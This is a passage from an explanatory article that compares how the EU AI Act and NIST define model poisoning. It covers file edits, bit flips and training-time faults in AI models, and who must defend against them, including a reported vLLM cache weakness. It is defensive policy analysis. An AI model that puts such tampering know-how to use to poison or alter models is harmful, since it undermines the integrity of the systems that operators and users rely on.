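The list does not explicitly name hardware faults. The article separately calls for resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system, but that passage is about reliability rather than deliberate attacks.

The Act and NIST define "model poisoning" differently. If an attacker edits a finished model's file and the owner deploys it without further training, NIST's definition applies but the Act's does not, because the Act's definition requires that the altered component be used in training. If the owner fine-tunes the edited model first, both definitions apply. A bit flip in a deployed model and a fault in the activations during training both fall outside the Act's definition, although the general rule could still cover either.

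### Who is expected to defend against them?

The AI Act places the duty in Article 15 on the provider, the organisation that develops a high-risk system or puts it on the market under its own name. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction adds that providers should consider the underlying computing infrastructure "as appropriate". A provider can publish hashes and build checks into the software, but often cannot control the memory in a customer's machine or a rented server.

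NIST's report is non-binding guidance. According to National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*, it is mainly for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems. That audience doesn't obviously include memory manufacturers, who alone can make memory cells less prone to flipping.

Several parties therefore share the work of defence. During training, whoever runs the training machines has to provide the protection, since the developer's data checks can't detect a fault in the activations. Breier and colleagues point to an older defence from cryptography, which repeats each instruction and compares the results, but doubling or tripling the whole computation would be a very large overhead for a neural network. After release, the operator can turn on ECC and keep untrusted programs off the same machine. Neither the model's developer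 nor the operator usually writes the libraries and serving software, so checks on code and caches depend on the maintainers of that software.

Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the cache weakness to the vLLM project in April 2026 and offered a patch. The maintainers declined it because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments. An operator who disagrees can add the check independently, or use an existing vLLM setting to stop different groups of customers from sharing cached text, though the system will then compute the same text more than once.
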